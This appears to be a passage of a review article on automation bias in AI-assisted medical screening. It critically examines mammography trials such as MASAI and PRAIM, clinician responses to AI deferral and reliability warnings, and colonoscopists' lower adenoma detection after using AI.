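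| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions removed nearly all the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral was not a prediction that the patient was free of the condition. Jabbour and colleagues think some may still have understood it that way. Another possibility is that the displayed predictions drew the clinicians' attention to other conditions.

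The overall benefit is uncertain. The researchers compared each AI group with the decisions made without AI, but did not compare the AI groups with each other, so the improvement from 50% to 55% could be due to chance. They also chose which predictions to hide by looking up the correct diagnoses, and about 11% of the hidden predictions were right. Real software would have to use its own uncertainty estimates instead, and would still display any error made with high confidence.

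Clinicians missed more treatments when the AI deferred than when they had no AI, but the increase was two percentage points among those who had used decision-support tools before and 13 points among those who had not. Experience with such tools might teach people what a deferral means. However, the experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians, and the study was too small to test the comparison formally.

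In a screening programme, this kind of error would mean more missed cancers. A reader who is already reassured by an unmarked image might also be reassured by a message that the AI has no opinion.

Verboom and others proposed a different arrangement, in which the AI decides alone when it is confident and two radiologists read the remaining examinations. Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, describes how they tested it in 2025 on 41,469 past Dutch examinations. They chose the cut-offs on half of the data and tested them on the other half. Their best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the average probability (p) of cancer that the AI gave its most suspicious region. The usual formula for a yes-or-no outcome is

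entropy = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the AI's estimated probability of cancer is 50%. It falls to about 0.20 when that probability is 5% or 95%.

Radiologists would have read 61.9% of the examinations, cutting their workload by 38%. The recall rate would have been 23.6 per 1,000 women instead of 23.9, and the cancer detection rate would have stayed at 6.6 per 1,000. Allegretto prints these rates as percentages, but cancers found at screening made up only 0.8% of the examinations. The AI was better at telling cancers from healthy cases when its predictions were confident (AUC 0.96) than when they were uncertain (AUC 0.87).

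The AI's confident predictions could still be wrong. Under the proposed arrangement, it would have cleared a 52-year-old woman with ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer confined to the milk ducts, without any radiologist looking at her image. The image scored 30, which the system classed as a certain prediction. At her actual screening, the first radiologist also passed the image, but the second flagged it and arbitration led to her recall.

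The two radiologists can work without seeing the AI's opinion, which would prevent them from copying it. But the test reused decisions that radiologists had made during ordinary screening, on the assumption that they would decide the same way when given a list of uncertain examinations. The respiratory failure experiment gives reason to doubt this, because clinicians behaved differently once they knew that the AI had deferred. Radiologists might also become more suspicious if they knew that the software had classed every image on their list as uncertain. Verboom told Allegretto that her team planned a prospective study.

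Software can instead show readers when to trust it. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes in more detail the reliability warnings presented at the RSNA conference. The display has three zones, for reliable positive predictions, reliable negative predictions, and uncertain cases in which radiologists should use their own judgement. Average sensitivity was 95% with this display (93% in Hall's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without assistance.

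The comparison with unassisted reading suggests that the researchers tested readers as well as the algorithm, but Hall does not give the number of readers. The three sensitivities equal 57, 44 and 37 out of 60, so the test may have included as few as 60 readings of cancers. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly. A sensitivity gain this large with similar specificity would normally raise the AUC too, so the sample may have been too small to detect the increase. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, called for larger reader studies and tests in varied screening populations.

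### Difficulty, time pressure and training

These studies do not establish whether readers defer more to AI on hard cases, where they are less sure of themselves. Verboom reported that radiologists made more mistakes on examinations on which the AI was also uncertain, which shows only that some images are difficult for both. Fogliato and colleagues chose images on which experts had disagreed, so they could not compare anchoring on hard and easy ones. Clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred to them (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI), so the AI's deferral may itself make a case seem harder.

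There is even less direct evidence about time pressure in mammography. The Milan researchers suggest it as one reason readers shown heat maps still followed about one in six false suggestions, but their experiment compared displays and did not test time limits. Conti and colleagues illustrate automation bias with a radiologist in a busy session who signs off an unmarked image without looking closely. The example is plausible but does not show that a slower schedule would prevent the error.

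Researchers have tested training more directly, with mixed results. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people who knew about the drawbacks of CAD beforehand relied on it less but still benefited from it. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* tested different introductory tutorials on radiologists who assessed lung nodules. After seeing the AI's output, the radiologists changed their estimate of malignancy in 32 of 140 assessments, raising it in 24. Neither the type of tutorial nor the form of the AI's output significantly affected their assessments.

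Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues varied how much explanatory information radiologists received and which attitude towards AI they were encouraged to adopt before reading, but the radiologists followed right and wrong suggestions alike. In the prostate experiment, even showing radiologists their own accuracy and the AI's did not improve their later decisions. A warning may therefore change how people approach a search task without helping experts recognise which of the AI's opinions to reject.

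Published advice is more confident than these results justify. Conti and colleagues recommend training, explanations and standard workflows, but acknowledge that direct evidence is limited. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, calls for an independent first reading, calibrated probabilities and a record of every time a pathologist overrules the AI. The Milan researchers also suggest an unaided first reading, although readers in their study gave up correct first impressions in a third of the cases where a false suggestion followed.

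Pesapane advises radiologists to write a one-line note whenever they overrule the software or it overrules them, so that after a year they know where it fails in their department. In the earlier example, a reader would dismiss about 400 of the AI's marks a year, and the notes would soon show which harmless features it tends to flag. The notes would not cover cancers that both the reader and the AI missed, because there would be no disagreement to record, so the service would have to add interval cancers as they were diagnosed.

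## Results in working screening programmes

Researchers studying working screening programmes do not know in advance which images show cancer, so they have to look for over-reliance in outcomes such as the number of cancers found. These outcomes also depend on how good the software is and how many people read each image.

The older CAD software looked promising but disappointed in practice. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) report that Fenton and others found no rise in detection of invasive cancers after clinics introduced it. Detection of in situ (non-invasive) cancers rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, though chance could explain the rise. Other studies found that CAD increased false alarms and costs, and Lång and colleagues conclude that its use in screening could not be justified. These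 results don't show whether readers relied on CAD too much or whether it gave them too little help.

### The MASAI trial

The first randomised trial of modern AI in breast screening was MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which Lång leads in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, the software used in the Dutch eye-tracking experiment. Sixteen radiologists read images for both groups. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

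Two radiologists read each examination that the software gave its top score of 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read each of the others. The second radiologist could see the first one's opinion, as is usual in that region. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to display the marks only after they had read the images. The scores were visible from the start, in the worklist and on the image monitor. The highest-scoring 1% of examinations carried a special label, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

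The MASAI researchers wanted the scores to influence the readers. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, call this a "beneficial bias". Radiologists who know that cancer is very rare among low-scoring examinations and common among high-scoring ones should raise fewer false alarms in the first group and miss fewer cancers in the second. The trial thus deliberately used the shift in threshold that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues observed at the Karolinska, at the risk of more missed cancers among the low-scoring examinations.

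*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results. The table combines these results with the detection and workload figures from Hernström and colleagues.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
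| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading to the rate with double reading was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed as no worse than double reading (non-inferior), but they did not show that it was better. The result is compatible with anywhere from about 33 fewer to about 17 more interval cancers in the AI group than double reading would have produced. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reports that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%.

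The difference in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), but it depends on which cancers the researchers could count. Known cancers are those found at screening plus the interval cancers, and the percentages match 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so many of the 65 extra ones in the AI group probably had counterparts in the control group that nobody had yet diagnosed. Similarly, a cancer that a radiologist dismissed because of a low score lowers the measured sensitivity only if it is diagnosed before the next screen.

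### Signs of deference in MASAI

After the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues argued that the scores and marks did not seem to have caused harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate had not changed. It hardly changed in the full trial either, with radiologists recalling 772 healthy women in the AI group and 765 in the control group. But this comparison covers only commission errors. Missing an unmarked cancer does not raise the false-positive rate, and searching less might even lower it. Having one reader instead of two also reduces false alarms, which could have offset some of those that misleading marks caused.

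The radiologists were willing to overrule the software. They were told to recall nearly everyone with the special label, but recalled only 38.9% of these women. In the analysis of the first 80,000 women, they recalled 189 of 490, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. Whether they were right not to recall the others depends on how many later developed interval cancers.

Omission errors would mostly occur at the other end of the scale. The next table, from the same early analysis, shows what the radiologists found at each score level.

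| AI score | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 72.3 |

Images with scores of 1 to 7 carried no marks, so the six cancers found there resemble the unmarked cancers in the Nottingham experiment. If the AI's output lowered the detection of such cancers from 71% to 39%, as it did in Nottingham, about 15 would have been present, and unaided readers would have found about 11 of them. The loss would be five cancers among some 40,000 women. Over the same period, screening detected 41 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group.

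MASAI could therefore have produced its good results even with an effect as large as the one in the laboratory. This estimate is very rough because it rests on six cancers, and it omits higher-scoring cancers whose marks were in the wrong place. The trial's totals cannot show whether AI led radiologists to overlook cancers. If it helped them find 100 cancers in the full trial and caused them to overlook 24, the difference between the groups would be 76, the same as if it had helped them find 76 and caused them to overlook none. Interval cancer counts have the same weakness, because a cancer that AI helped to find early can offset one that it caused a reader to miss.

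The balance between gains and losses may change as radiologists get used to the software. The AI group detected 20% more cancers than the control group in the early analysis and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and come to trust it more as further tests on recalled women confirmed its findings. But this feedback leaves out cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed. In 2023, Lång and colleagues warned that good trial results might themselves lead to over-reliance over time.

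### Warnings and normal tags in Germany

The German study PRAIM shows in more detail how readers responded to AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers the examinations of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose whether to use AI software for each case. The software came from Vara, a company that employs some of the researchers.

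The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in the worklist before they opened the images. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations normal, the software showed a warning that the radiologist had to accept or reject. The remaining examinations had no tag or warning.

The AI group consisted of the examinations that at least one of the two radiologists had reported with the software. Its adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment is important because some radiologists used the software for examinations tagged normal and switched to their usual viewer for the rest, which left a larger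 share of the cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their planned analysis.

Radiologists saw the safety net's warning on 2,233 examinations. They accepted it on 1,077 (48%) and rejected it on the rest. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although in some cases the other radiologist might have flagged the woman anyway. The rejected warnings could have been false alarms, or they could have pointed to further cancers, in which case the radiologists under-relied on the AI. The researchers plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

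Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read examinations tagged normal, compared with 30 seconds for those on which the software gave no opinion and 99 seconds for those that triggered the safety net. Mean reading times were 39 seconds with the normal tag and 67 seconds without it. The tag may have made radiologists hurry, but images that the software classifies as clearly normal are probably also easier for people to read. The researchers could not time readings done without the software, so they had no baseline for comparison.

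The software also tagged the examinations of women whose radiologists never saw the tags. Researchers can therefore compare how many cancers radiologists found with and without AI support among examinations tagged normal.

| Examinations the AI tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
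| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 examinations | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers, but at the control group's rate they would have found about 36. The AI group's rate was 0.55 times the control group's, which happens to match the ratio of the Nottingham readers' detection rates with and without AI. But with only 45 cancers in total, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.0, so the evidence for any difference between the groups is weak.

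The way radiologists chose their software could also have produced the gap. A radiologist who noticed a doubtful spot on an examination tagged normal could switch to the usual viewer, which had better tools for inspecting it, and a cancer found there would count towards the control group. The recall rates also fit poorly with over-reliance. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the normal tag may prevent false recalls through automation bias, yet women with this tag were recalled slightly more often in the AI group than in the control group. If radiologists had been accepting the tag without checking the images properly, they should have recalled fewer of these women.

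Even if the tag caused the whole shortfall, radiologists would have missed 16 cancers because of it, while the warnings led to 204 diagnoses. The software would then have made radiologists worse at finding the cancers it missed but still increased the total number found.

Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls. The same imbalance explains this result. The calculation counts as losses only the 20 cancers that radiologists found among these examinations, because any they overlooked would have gone undetected either way.

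### Replacing one of the readers

ScreenTrustCAD, reported by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, tested AI as an independent reader by comparing different combinations of readers on the same women. According to the review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, one radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. The ratio of cancers detected was 1.04 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09).

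*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* points out that the radiologists could not see the AI's results while reading. The same human readings counted towards both combinations, so the trial could not detect whether radiologists searched less carefully because software would check the same images. Every woman also had two human readers, so no radiologist worked with software as the only other check, as would happen in a programme that replaced one of the two readers with AI.

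*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that detection also rose in AI-STREAM, a Korean study in a programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram. The detection rate was 5.70 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without, and recalls did not change significantly. The reviewers pooled this result with those of MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD but advise against using the average, because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

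The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI-assisted reading in Denmark was associated with a higher cancer detection rate (8.2 per 1,000, compared with 7.0) and fewer false positives (1.63%, compared with 2.39%). A change of threshold alone would normally have raised or lowered both rates. If the women were comparable, readers using the software had become better at telling cancers from healthy breasts.

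### Separating the gains from the losses

To measure the losses directly, researchers need the software's result for every examination, including those that radiologists read without it. They could then compare how often radiologists found the cancers that the software had missed, with and without seeing its output. The list of cancers the software missed has to include interval cancers and those found at the next screening round, because otherwise it would contain only cancers that a radiologist had caught.

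Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that her team is running the same software on the control group's images to test whether AI reduces false positives among low-risk examinations and missed cancers among high-risk ones. Over-reliance would lead to more missed cancers among the low-risk examinations, and the same data could show this increase.

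The number of cancers will be small, however. About 40,000 women in MASAI's AI group would have had scores of 1 to 7, and at the rate in the early analysis, radiologists would have found only about eight cancers among them. Even if they had found twice as many in the control group, chance could explain the difference. EDITH has about four times as many women in each arm, but would still provide only a few dozen such cancers if its software performed similarly.

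A fair comparison of radiologists who see the AI score with those who don't also needs the same number of readers in each group. In MASAI, one radiologist read each low-scoring examination in the AI group, while two read each one in the control group. A lower detection rate in the AI group could therefore result from having one fewer reader rather than from seeing the score. A trial could separate these effects by randomly hiding the score from some of the radiologists who read alone.

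The Swedish team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible at screening. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. That would be 16 to 25 of the 82 interval cancers in MASAI's AI group. If the software gave such a cancer a score of 10 and marked the right place, the readers who cleared it under-relied on the AI. If the software gave it a low score, they may have over-relied, but an unaided reader might have missed it too. The researchers would need to know whether visible cancers with low scores were more common among the AI group's interval cancers than among the control group's.

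### Colonoscopy without AI, after AI

Working with AI could also change how well clinicians perform when it is switched off. The evidence comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez ranks the evidence that AI helps as strongest there and in breast screening. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, which found that AI raised the ADR by 8.1 percentage points.

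Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the introduction with 648 that doctors performed without AI in the three months after it. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the software. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of 27.6 years.

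The patients in the second period were slightly younger and included more men. Adenomas are less common in younger people and more common in men, so these differences would have opposite effects on the detection rate. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds, compared with 0.73 in the raw figures, so age and sex do not explain the fall. But the patients may have differed in other ways. The colonoscopies were diagnostic, not screening, and the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in who was referred over the winter could be mistaken for a change in the doctors' performance.

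Some other results don't fit well with a general decline in searching. Among patients with at least one adenoma, doctors found an average of 1.91 adenomas per patient before and 1.92 after, although less careful searching should have lowered this number too. Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy also stayed the same, at about 0.06, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. All these figures have margins of error wide enough to allow for a moderate decline.

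Even if AI caused the fall in the ADR, the doctors may have become used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively on days when none appeared. "Deskilling" may be the wrong word for this, because doctors with decades of experience seem unlikely to have lost their skill within three months, and they could perhaps break a habit more quickly than they could relearn a skill. The results may also not carry over to mammography, because a colonoscopist has to steer the camera to bring each part of the bowel into view, while someone reading a mammogram sees the same images however hard they look.

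If screening readers carried such a habit into a trial's control readings, the benefit of AI would look larger than it is. MASAI provides a rough check. The researchers planned the trial expecting five screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women in the control group, the rate in the existing programme. The radiologists found 5.1 per 1,000 in the early analysis and 5.0 in the full trial. They showed no sign of reading worse without AI, but the margin of error of about 0.6 could hide a modest decline.
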